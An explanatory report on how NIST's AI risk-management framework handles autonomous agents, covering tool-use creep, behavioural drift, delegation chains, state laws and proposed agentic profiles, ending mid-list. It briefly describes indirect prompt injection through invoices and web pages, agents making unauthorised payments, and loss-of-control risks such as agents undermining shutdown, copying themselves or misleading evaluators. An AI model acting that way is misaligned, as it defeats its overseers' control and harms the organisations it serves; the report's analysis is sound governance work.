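# Risk Categories for Autonomous AI Agents in Risk-Management Frameworks: Tool Use, Behavioural Drift and Delegated Responsibility

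## What AI agents are and how NIST's framework manages AI risk

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query, a payment or a computer command. Organisations in the United States commonly manage AI risks with a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024, before agents that act unsupervised were widely used. People now disagree about whether the two documents need new risk categories for agents.

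### How an agent works

The simplest chatbots answer a person's question with text, then do nothing until the person types again. If the text is wrong, a human reader has a chance to catch the error before it has consequences.

An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool request that gives the tool's name and inputs. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, or when the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, and points out that the record of earlier steps gives the agent a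 short-term memory.

Ordinary automation also runs a series of steps, but a programmer fixes their order. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* describes four stages of development: single calls to a model, calls that could use a tool, chains of calls that developers wrote in code, and most recently agents, where the developer hands control of the loop to the model. A reviewer can read a chain's code and list the steps it will take. An agent's path depends on what each tool returns, so a reviewer can list its tools but not the sequences in which it will use them.

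NIST defines agent systems similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Under this definition, an agent system has at least one generative AI model, plus scaffolding that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". It may contain several sub-agents and can run with little or no human oversight. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and systems that only retrieve documents before answering.

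An imaginary company's accounts department runs an invoice agent with three tools, which let it read the department's mail, look up suppliers in a database and pay bills. An invoice for $4,200 arrives from a paper supplier. The agent reads it, looks up the supplier, finds that the bank details match, makes the payment, reads the bank's confirmation and moves on to the next message. If the details had not matched, the same loop would have ended with a note to a clerk.

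Six months later the company gives the agent a web browser, because some suppliers now post invoices on their own sites. Some weeks later it lets the agent set up helper agents to speed up month-end work. The model is still the one the company tested, but what it can access and what can affect it have changed a good deal.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after Congress called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

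The first half of the document describes a trustworthy AI system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. The second half, the Core, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered outcomes called subcategories. Govern alone has six categories and nineteen subcategories. Subcategories describe what an organisation should achieve but not how to achieve it. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests methods.

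Govern covers policies, culture and who is responsible for what across the whole organisation. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), subcategory Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. The imaginary company would need to list its invoice agent and give someone time to keep the list current.

Map establishes the context for one system, including its purpose, the people it affects and the ways it could fail. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Map 3.5, it should also define, assess and document human oversight. For example, it might record that a clerk approves every payment above $5,000.

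The Measure function covers testing and tracking a system, both before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. Under Measure 2.4, an organisation monitors how the system and its components function and behave in production. Here the company would log the agent's payments and how often it stops to ask a clerk.

In the Manage function, an organisation uses the findings to rank its risks and decide whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. Manage 2.2 calls for mechanisms that sustain the value of a system after deployment. Under this outcome, the company would retest the agent or narrow what it may do if the log showed the agent paying invoices it used to question.

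NIST says the Core is not a checklist. Organisations may choose which subcategories to apply, and once Govern is in place they may take the other functions in any order. This flexibility makes the AI RMF usable by small firms as well as banks, but it also means that two companies can both truthfully report following it when one monitors its agents closely and the other hardly at all.

NIST and others write profiles to adapt the AI RMF to narrower purposes. A profile applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to one setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or activity common to many industries.

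### The Generative AI Profile

The best-known cross-sectoral profile is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), number NIST AI 600-1, or the Generative AI Profile for short. It names twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
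2. Confabulation: false content in a confident tone, which most people call hallucination.
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: easier production of threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm and crime.
4. Data Privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal and sensitive data.
5. Environmental Impacts: damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing.
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups, and unwanted sameness in outputs.
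7. Human-AI Configuration: over-reliance on a system, undue aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it.
8. Information Integrity: cheaper production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information Security: lower barriers to cyberattacks, and more openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual Property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
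11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: synthetic sexual abuse imagery and similar material.
12. Value Chain and Component Integration: third-party data, models and software of unclear origin or quality.

About half of these risks concern the content of a model's output, as one would expect of a document from 2024. Several still apply to the invoice agent. One is confabulation, since the agent could make up a bank account number that does not exist. Under Information Security, NIST describes prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that makes a model behave in unintended ways. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker plants it in data that the system is likely to retrieve. An agent that reads incoming mail is vulnerable to indirect injection because anyone can send it an invoice with instructions in small white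 type. By the time NIST wrote the document, security researchers had used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, more than 200 in all according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024). NIST arranges the actions by AI RMF subcategory and gives each an identifier, so GV-1.6-003 is the third suggested action for Govern 1.6. Each table shows the risks beside each action that it addresses, and a note below the table lists the relevant kinds of work, such as AI deployment or governance and oversight. GV-1.6-003 lists what an organisation might record about a system in its inventory: the origin of its data, known issues, human oversight roles, special rights over the data, and the underlying model with its version and means of access. The list does not include the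 tools that the system can call.

The public working group behind NIST's profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and the profile contains no suggested actions for many AI RMF subcategories. NIST also included only risks with empirical evidence at the time, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That choice was defensible in July 2024, but because of it, readers can infer very little about how serious an agent risk is today from its absence from the profile.

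NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The common way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the invoice agent pays a slightly wrong amount on one invoice in a hundred, at an average cost of $50, and pays a fraudster on one invoice in ten thousand, at a cost of $20,000. The frequent error then costs an average of 50 cents per invoice and the rare one $2, so the rare one deserves more attention.

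The estimates of likelihood and loss depend on the agent in use being the same as the one the company assessed. Giving the agent a web browser makes it more likely to encounter a fraudulent page, and raising its payment limit increases the size of the loss. Even without such changes, the likelihoods are hard to estimate, and NIST concedes that the science of measuring AI is generally immature.

### Tool-use creep, behavioural drift and delegation chains

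The dispute over agents turns largely on three ways in which an assessment can stop describing the system in use.

Tool-use creep, which some writers call privilege creep or authority creep, is growth in the tools and permissions an agent holds or uses beyond those in its assessment. The invoice agent passed its assessment with three tools and now also has a browser and the power to create other agents, each added for a sensible reason. Creep can also happen without a new tool. If the finance team raises the payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the largest possible loss on one payment grows tenfold. The traditional safeguard in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

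Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent behaves in use compared with its recorded behaviour in testing or at approval. In testing, for example, the invoice agent might flag every invoice whose bank details differ from the supplier database, but by autumn it might pay some of these invoices without flagging them. The cause may be an update from the model's vendor or a change in how suppliers word their invoices. Drift can occur even if the agent's permissions have not changed.

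NIST has used the word "drift" for years. *Manage*, the NIST Playbook chapter on the Manage function, applies it to any shift in a system's performance and trustworthiness after deployment, and recommends regular monitoring. A familiar example is a predictive model that grows less accurate as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. With an agent, the pattern of actions shifts, and a company can miss this if it checks only whether each finished task looks right.

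A delegation chain is the sequence from a person, through one or more agents, to the final action. The finance manager tells the invoice agent to clear the backlog, and the agent sets up a helper to confirm a supplier's new bank details. The helper opens a fraudster's web page and reports the details as confirmed, and the invoice agent pays. No employee saw the page, and the bank's records show only that the company's agent made a payment. Responsibility might lie with the manager who gave the order, the colleague who allowed helpers, the firm that supplied the model, or some combination of them.

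People who handle AI incidents recognise these problems. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they discussed weak control over agents' credentials and permissions, changes in model behaviour that conventional monitoring may miss, and the difficulty of tracing events across agents' workflows. The workshop is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

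### Where the documents stand

AI RMF 1.0 remains the current version. NIST states on the framework's web page that it is revising the document, but it listed no draft among its AI news as of 5 December 2026. One public instruction for the revision comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes at the top of the online text. That instruction has no bearing on agents. NIST will update the Playbook after it releases the revised framework. In April 2026 it also issued a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

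An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order did not change which technologies the term covers. The former Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Older documents may keep their wording, so the AI RMF still has "AI" in its name, while NIST's newest publications have "SI" in theirs.

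NIST has published its recent work on agents separately from the AI RMF, and most of it concerns security. Its January 2026 request for information was open for comment until March. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", open for comment until 18 December.

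Those practices introduce the term "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. If the invoice agent paid a bill unprompted, against company policy, that could be a control incident. If it paid because an attacker had hidden an instruction in an invoice, the three agencies would count the payment as instructed and so outside the definition, even though the company would have lost the same money.

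There are four competing views on what NIST's framework lacks and what to do about it. The first is that the framework already covers agents, and organisations need to apply it properly before anyone extends it. The second is that it needs risk categories made for agents, added through agentic profiles of the AI RMF such as those that the Cloud Security Alliance and UC Berkeley have proposed. The third is that agents are mainly a security and identity problem, to be solved with credentials, narrow permissions and access controls. The fourth is that written rules come too late for systems that act in seconds, so software has to enforce the rules automatically while the agent runs.

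## The case that the existing NIST framework already covers agents

NIST wrote its framework for AI systems, and agents are AI systems. The first of the four views holds that this is largely enough to show that the framework covers them. On this view, a company that loses track of what its invoice agent can do has applied the framework badly, and a longer list of risks would not have helped because the company neglected the existing one.

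### The argument from NIST's own text

The AI RMF defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents. Its subcategories specify outcomes rather than techniques, so a new technology does not automatically create a gap in coverage. For example, Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring in production, which makes as much sense for an agent that pays bills as for a model that scores loan applications, although the monitoring itself will be quite different.

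NIST meant profiles to supply the detail, but not to stand alone. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST states that the actions in the AI RMF and the Playbook already apply to generative AI, and encourages organisations to use them alongside the profile's own. So anyone looking for a gap has to read all three together. Some complaints about missing agent risks come from reading only the Generative AI Profile.

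The framework also covers tool-use creep, at least on paper. In the AI RMF Core, NIST makes users responsible for continuing to apply the Map function as a system's context, capabilities and risks evolve. The imaginary company changed its invoice agent's capabilities when it added a web browser, so it should have gone back to Map, worked out what a fraudulent web page could do, and decided again whether to go ahead. If it skipped this, it departed from the framework as written in 2023.

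There is also a practical argument against adding categories for agents. Each new category costs money to apply, and small firms feel the cost most. New categories will also become outdated. The 2024 list was written before anyone could foresee how companies would use agents in 2026, and there is no reason to think a list written in 2026 will last longer.

### What industry has asked for

It is hard to find anyone who defends this position in full, so the case above rests on NIST's text. The obvious place to look for a defender is the responses to NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security. NIST pointed respondents to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile, among other documents, and asked whether those documents needed extensions for agents.

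Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all wanted material on agents added to the AI RMF and to NIST's security documents. This position falls well short of saying that the existing documents are enough. Respondents generally treated agents as different in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many-step action at machine speed.

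Wallsten and Oh Lam give no counts, and the respondents were self-selected, so "most common" is an informed reading of the filings rather than a measurement. The request also concerned only security, so an organisation that thinks the AI RMF handles accountability well had no particular reason to say so.

The trade associations' position allows for additions to the NIST framework. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objects to obligations but would welcome more guidance. In its March 2026 filing with NIST, it warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements" and asked NIST to define agents clearly and represent them in existing and future versions of the AI RMF. It wanted the text to cover the scope of an agent's permissions, its credentials and memory, runtime monitoring, containment, and audit logs detailed enough for an investigation.

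The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a global trade association, made a similar argument in its November 2025 paper *Understanding Agentic AI*. Collins's *ITI Urges Policy Action to Address Agentic AI Risks, Strengthen Governance* (2025) reports that ITI recommended adapting existing frameworks such as the AI RMF to agents. ITI also warned that attackers could gain unauthorised access to an agent's tools, and that accountability becomes difficult when an agent's own decision causes harm. The MeriTalk editor Grace Dille describes the recommendation more loosely, as a call to consider how existing frameworks can apply. Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0* (2026) reports that ITI later encouraged NIST to provide more guidance on agents, in comments on a draft profile of NIST's cybersecurity framework.

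Industry, then, mostly wants NIST to add guidance on agents to its existing documents and to keep those documents voluntary. The stricter claim, that the current text is already sufficient, has to be judged on the text itself.

### The alleged gaps, clause by clause

The table compares the main concerns about agents with the AI RMF Core, the Generative AI Profile, and *Measure*, NIST's Playbook chapter on the Measure function.

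| Concern | What NIST already asks for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools an agent holds | An inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6); risk controls for a system's components (Map 4.2); policies on third-party risks (Govern 6.1) | An inventory of tools by the harm each could do |
| Tools added after approval | Change management after deployment (Manage 4.1) | A new tool or permission as a named trigger for reassessment |
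| Behavioural drift | Monitoring of behaviour in production (Measure 2.4); comparison with results from before deployment (Playbook) | A metric for an agent's actions, as distinct from its outputs |
| Instructions hidden in data | A description of indirect prompt injection (Generative AI Profile, section 2.9); security evaluation (Measure 2.7) | Specific controls on what tools return to an agent |
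| Human oversight | Defined and documented oversight processes (Map 3.5); roles for people who work with or oversee AI (Govern 3.2) | Any guide to which actions need a person's approval |
| Agents that pass work to agents | Clear roles and responsibilities (Govern 2.1); executive responsibility for risk decisions (Govern 2.3) | A rule for how much authority one agent may pass to another |
| Switching an agent off | Safe decommissioning (Govern 1.7); means to disengage or deactivate a system (Manage 2.4) | Withdrawal of the agent's credentials; closure of any helpers it created |

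The existing texts are strongest on behavioural drift. The NIST Playbook uses the word "drift" in its guidance on Measure 2.4 and suggests a workable procedure. The organisation records how its metrics in production differ from the same metrics in pre-deployment testing, monitors for anomalies with methods such as control limits, and sets alerts for when the two sets of results diverge.

This works for the invoice agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent referred 6% of invoices to a clerk in testing. A batch of 1,000 invoices should then produce about 60 referrals, with a standard deviation from chance alone of √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 7.5. A common control limit is three standard deviations, so the company would set an alert for any batch with fewer than 38 referrals. If the agent begins to pay invoices that it used to question, and referrals fall to 20, the first such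 batch will trigger the alert. Nothing in this procedure is specific to agents, and the company could have set it up in 2023.

But the company had to come up with the idea of counting referrals itself. NIST's suggestions for Measure 2.4 concern input data, predictions and the quality of generated outputs. A company could follow them by checking that each payment was correct, and never notice that the agent had started taking bank details from web pages instead of the supplier database. The same Playbook chapter mentions action logging under Measure 2.5, but as one possible response to an alert that a system is operating outside its validated limits, and an agent's log needs to be running before anything goes wrong. The Generative AI Profile has no suggested actions for Measure 2.4. Critics are therefore right that NIST offers no measure of what an agent does on the way to its output, though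 any claim that NIST overlooked drift is wrong. It is harder to judge how well such a measure would work.

The NIST texts are weaker on tools. The Playbook advises organisations to monitor third-party tools, and an appendix to the Generative AI Profile warns that content delivered through plugins often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control". Both passages, however, are mostly about what comes into the system. The Playbook lists third-party tools as external inputs, alongside training data and reused components. This approach suits a search tool, whose main danger is bad information, but not a payment tool, whose danger lies in what the system sends out.

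Many of the relevant clauses, including Govern 6 and much of Map 4, also deal with third-party software and data. The suggested actions under them cover contracts, vendor assessments and intellectual property, most of which do not apply if the company's own programmers wrote the payment function. Map 4.2 still applies because it covers risk controls for every component, but the Generative AI Profile has no suggested actions for it either.

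A defender of the framework can reply that Map 5.1 already requires an organisation to document how likely and how large each identified impact is, and that a well-run company would surely consider the payment tool when doing this for the invoice agent. But a less careful company could assess "the invoice system" as a single item, estimate the cost of its usual errors, and record Map 5.1 as done. An inventory that listed each tool with the worst thing it could do would make that shortcut harder. It would also show that the browser, which cannot spend money, had made the payment tool more dangerous by giving fraudsters a way to reach the agent.

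Critics overstate their case on prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, claims in its draft agentic profile that injection through tool outputs has no equivalent in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Section 2.9 of that 2024 profile does not use the words "tool output", but it covers indirect injection through any data that a system is likely to retrieve, and a web page returned by a browser tool is retrieved data. The profile offers little defence against the attack, however. Its suggested actions include red-teaming, in which testers attack the system themselves, including with prompt injection. They do not include keeping retrieved text separate from instructions or limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content.

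The framework covers delegation least. Govern 2.1 calls for roles and responsibilities that are clear "to individuals and teams throughout the organization", and Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Both concern people, which is correct up to a point, because software cannot be held to account. When the invoice agent's helper approves a fraudster's bank details, a person had decided to allow helpers, and the framework already supports asking who that was.

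No subcategory of the framework prompts anyone to decide what authority an agent's helpers have. Before the invoice agent starts work, someone has to decide whether a helper it creates may also make payments, whether that helper may create others, and whether the helpers stop if the finance manager withdraws the original instruction. The closest the Generative AI Profile comes is section 2.12, where NIST observes that when a system has many third-party components, it may be difficult to trace its behaviour to any one of them. That observation covers tracing a fault, but not limiting what a helper may do.

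The guidance on decommissioning has a smaller gap of the same kind. For Govern 1.7, NIST suggests that an organisation retiring a generative AI system consider data retention, leaks, dependencies on other systems and users' emotional entanglement with it, but does not mention cancelling the system's passwords and access keys. This omission matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a forgotten agent that still has access to a bank account can do much more harm.

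Together, the clauses are broad enough for a conscientious organisation to manage an agent under them. But an auditor who found that a company had no list of its agent's tools could not point to a subcategory that required one. This may be tolerable in a voluntary framework, which is mainly meant to help organisations that want help. Even so, those organisations would have to work out for themselves what to record about tools and delegation, and each would do it differently.

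None of this shows that agents need new risk categories. NIST could keep the twelve risks as they are and add a suggested action under Govern 1.6 to list each system's tools and permissions, and another under Govern 2.1 to record what an agent may delegate. The comparison rules out the version of the first view in which nothing needs to be added. It is fairly consistent with a more modest version, in which the structure is sound but the suggested actions need additions, and this is close to what TechNet and most of the other respondents requested.

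### Why the Generative AI Profile leaves so much out

The omissions arose because NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which defined generative AI as models that produce "derived synthetic content" such as images, video, audio and text. That definition made content the natural concern, and one of the working group's four priorities was content provenance, or tracing where text or an image came from and whether someone has altered it.

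The effect shows even in the parts of the profile that could have served for agents. Under Measure 4.2, NIST suggests that organisations record each time a person or another system overrides a generative AI system's decision. For an agent, this would be one of the most useful records a company could keep. But NIST says the purpose of reviewing the overrides is to learn whether they "are linked to issues related to content provenance". Under Measure 2.7, on security, one suggested action is to survey users on whether they think the content is authentic.

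The profile hardly mentions autonomy. Its factors for sorting systems into risk tiers include psychological effects, offensive output, possible malicious use and dependencies on other IT systems, but not how much a system may do without approval. The suggested actions mention "autonomous agents" once, in a list of security threats that also includes eavesdropping and stolen models. There, agents are possible attackers of the organisation's system rather than systems the organisation might be running.

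Like Measure 2.4, the Map 3.5 subcategory on human oversight has no suggested actions. NIST says in a footnote that it may add the missing subcategories later.

NIST's rule of covering only risks with evidence behind them both supports and weakens the first view. The profile includes indirect prompt injection because researchers had demonstrated it. It omits the risk of a company's agent handing its authority to other agents, which was mostly an idea in early 2024. Under NIST's rule, that omission was right at the time but should end when the evidence arrives. NIST promised that future revisions would add risks and actions as evidence accumulated, and defenders can fairly cite that promise as proof that the framework has a way to keep up. But in making the promise, NIST also conceded that the 2024 text was incomplete, and an organisation deploying an agent now has to work with that text.

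### What depends on the answer in law

Whether the texts are complete would matter less if they were only advice. Some legislators have made them part of a legal defence.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as inciting self-harm or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the accused 60 days to fix the violation, and penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from others or adversarial testing, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for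 AI risk.

Texas therefore chose the NIST text with the least guidance on running an agent. A company could substantially comply with the profile without listing its agent's tools, and its internal review would still count. Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, any suggested actions for agents that NIST adds would raise the standard in Texas without a new vote by legislators. This gives companies a reason to care about the exact wording of a voluntary document, and perhaps to prefer that NIST add little to it. It is unclear whether a profile from an industry body or a university would qualify as a recognised framework.

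The Texas defence is narrow, however. Violating the act depends on intent, so a company whose invoice agent pays a fraudster by mistake would almost certainly not violate it and would not need the defence.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, came closer to the ordinary uses of agents. It covered systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. That would include an agent that screened job applicants, but not an invoice agent. A company that found and cured its own violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework. The Act referred to the AI RMF itself, including the subcategories on monitoring and oversight that the Generative AI Profile omits.

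That text is a poor guide to a company's position today, and a company in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with published reservations, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for another attempt to rewrite it. The 2024 defence still shows how readily a legislature will use NIST's work to define reasonable conduct.

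NIST's text can gain legal weight even without such a statute. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a published NIST standard on agents would become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits, and that federal purchasers and insurers would adopt it too. They offer this as a forecast and cite no cases about agents. If they are right, a company whose agent paid a fraudster could argue that it followed all of NIST's current guidance, which does not suggest an inventory of tools. The unpaid supplier could answer that the danger was obvious anyway. American courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care but not proof, so the company could lose even if it had followed all the guidance.

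## The case for adding risk categories made for agents

Supporters of adding risk categories for agents argue that agents fail in ways that other software does not, and that companies will keep missing these failures until a framework lists them as separate risks. NIST could close most of the gaps in its texts with a few more suggested actions, but these supporters think that would be too little.

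### How agents' failures differ

When a chatbot invents a bank account number, a reader can still catch the mistake, but if the invoice agent invents one, it sends the money there. The bank may be unable to get the money back. The company may not find out until the real supplier asks why it has not been paid, perhaps a month later. By then, the agent may have made the same mistake on many other invoices.

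In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give two more examples from their work at Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. An agent with permission to delete files may read an instruction too broadly, and a group of agents with conflicting goals may behave in a way that nobody intended. They add that an agent acting at machine speed leaves people no time to review each decision properly.

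An agent's risk depends more on what it is allowed to do than on how advanced its model is. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, compares a very large model that only writes text with a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can write to a database. Only the smaller one can act. This is a reason not to sort agents by the content they produce, the approach NIST used for about half of the twelve risks in its Generative AI Profile. Tool permissions do limit an agent's behaviour, but instructions often fail to, which is why prompt injection works. *Mind the Gap* therefore overstates the case when it says that both strictly bound what an agent does.

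Software has taken fast, irreversible actions for decades. Trading programs, for example, buy and sell shares faster than anyone can follow, and banks control them with position limits and cut-off switches. But those programs follow rules that programmers wrote, while an agent acts just as quickly and irreversibly through steps that nobody wrote down, often taking in text from strangers as it works. That combination is a fair reason to treat agents separately, even if "different in kind" is a little strong.

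Shared categories would also be useful in practice, whether or not agents are fundamentally different. Banks already check that the models they rely on work as intended, a practice called model risk management. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), US banking agencies issued new guidance on this practice in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. Banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each use different terms to describe agents, so customers and examiners have to rely on a bank's own account of its agent's reliability. With common categories, an examiner could at least ask two banks the same questions and compare their answers.

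### Whether NIST's testing model breaks down

Osmond and Jego go further, concluding that the AI RMF is structurally inadequate for auditing agents. NIST relies heavily on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They argue that this "breaks down" for agents because traditional testing compares a fixed output with a known correct answer, while an agent makes up a new series of steps each time.

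Osmond and Jego base this argument on how agents work and report no experiment to support it. They also take a narrow view of the testing that NIST asks for. Under Measure 2.3, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to actual use. Measure 2.6 covers whether a system can fail safely, and its safety metrics include real-time monitoring and response times. Measure 3.2 covers risks that current techniques cannot easily assess.

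A tester can still measure how often an unpredictable agent fails by running it many times and counting the failures. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster on a share *p* of invoices. The chance that *n* independent test invoices produce no such payment is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in ten thousand, the company needs about 30,000 test invoices without a failure, because the chance falls to 5% at that number when *p* is 0.0001. A company could run these tests with simulated payments, though few would test an accounts department's agent this thoroughly.

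The harder problem is that the calculation assumes the test invoices resemble the real ones. Fraudsters will try to write invoices unlike any in the test, and they will reuse each trick that works. The result also stops applying when the company gives the agent a browser, since none of the 30,000 runs involved a web page. A company therefore learns less from testing an agent than from testing a model that scores loan applications, but it is an exaggeration to say that testing "breaks down" for agents.

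### The Cloud Security Alliance's draft

In its draft agentic profile, published in March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance finds four gaps in the AI RMF and four in the Generative AI Profile, including the overstated one about injection through tool outputs. It proposes twelve extensions, three under each of NIST's four functions, so a company that already uses the framework would not have to start again. The extensions include a classification of tools, metrics for behavioural drift and a register of who is accountable for what an agent does.

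The draft also has four autonomy tiers. A company assigns each agent to a tier according to how much the agent may do without approval, and tiers with more autonomy carry heavier oversight duties. One of these duties is reassessment, which is due yearly, quarterly or monthly depending on the tier. A company can move an agent up or down a tier, but it has to record the decision.

At its first approval, the invoice agent had three tools and paid routine bills on its own, but a clerk approved every payment above $5,000, so a middle tier seems right. The browser it gained later exposed it to text from anyone with a website, and the power to create helpers let it pass on work that no employee had assigned. If the finance team also raised the payment limit to $50,000, the clerk would see very few payments before they went out, and the agent would belong in the top tier or close to it. Under the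 Alliance's scheme, a named person would have to approve the move to a higher tier, which might prompt the finance team to ask whether the helpers were worth it.

If an agent is equally likely to change on any day, a change goes unreviewed for half the reassessment interval on average. That is six months with yearly reviews, about six weeks with quarterly ones and two weeks with monthly ones. An agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month (an invented figure) would process an average of 6,000, 1,500 or 500 invoices under an outdated assessment.

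A better rule for changes the company makes itself would be to reassess the agent before the change takes effect. Scheduled reassessments are more useful for changes the company does not control, such as an unannounced model update or a gradual shift in what suppliers send.

The draft has much less authority than its format suggests. It is on the Alliance's labs site and is not a NIST document. Related notes on that site are labelled unofficial and AI-assisted, so anyone citing the draft as the Alliance's settled position should first check its label.

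There are also errors in how the draft maps its ideas to the AI RMF. It misdescribes at least six subcategories. This is what NIST's text covers under those numbers:

| Subcategory | Subject in NIST's text |
|---|---|
| Map 2.1 | The tasks a system will support and the methods it uses for them |
| Map 2.3 | Scientific integrity and testing, including experimental design and data selection |
| Map 3.1 | The potential benefits of the system's intended functions |
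| Manage 2.2 | Mechanisms that sustain the value of deployed systems |
| Manage 3.1 | Monitoring of risks and benefits from third-party resources |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans after deployment, including incident response and change management |

The mapping also omits Measure 2.4, on monitoring in production, and Govern 1.7, on decommissioning. These omissions matter more than the wrong labels. Measure 2.4 is the part of the AI RMF that comes closest to covering behavioural drift, so a reader who relied on the draft alone would think the existing framework weaker than it is.

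The twelve extensions can still be useful despite the mistakes. A company can use autonomy tiers, for example, whichever NIST number they are listed under. But the mistakes undermine the main attraction of a profile, which is that it fits a framework auditors and customers already know. A company that told an auditor it had met Map 3.1 by limiting its agent's tools would be citing a subcategory about benefits.

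### UC Berkeley's profile

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026. They too follow the AI RMF's four functions, but they give much more space to the harms that agents could cause. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) counts seven groups of risk and describes these six:

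- **Discrimination and toxicity:** feedback loops that amplify bias, and new inequality between people with good agents and people with poor ones or none.
- **Privacy and security:** leaks from an agent's memory, and malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.
- **Misinformation:** one agent's false output that other agents take in and reuse.
- **Malicious actors and misuse:** automation of several stages of a cyber or biological attack, and fraud or manipulation on a large scale.
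- **Human-computer interaction:** reduced oversight, and too much trust in agents that seem human.
- **Loss of control:** agents that act faster than anyone can respond, undermine shutdown, acquire resources, copy themselves or mislead evaluators.

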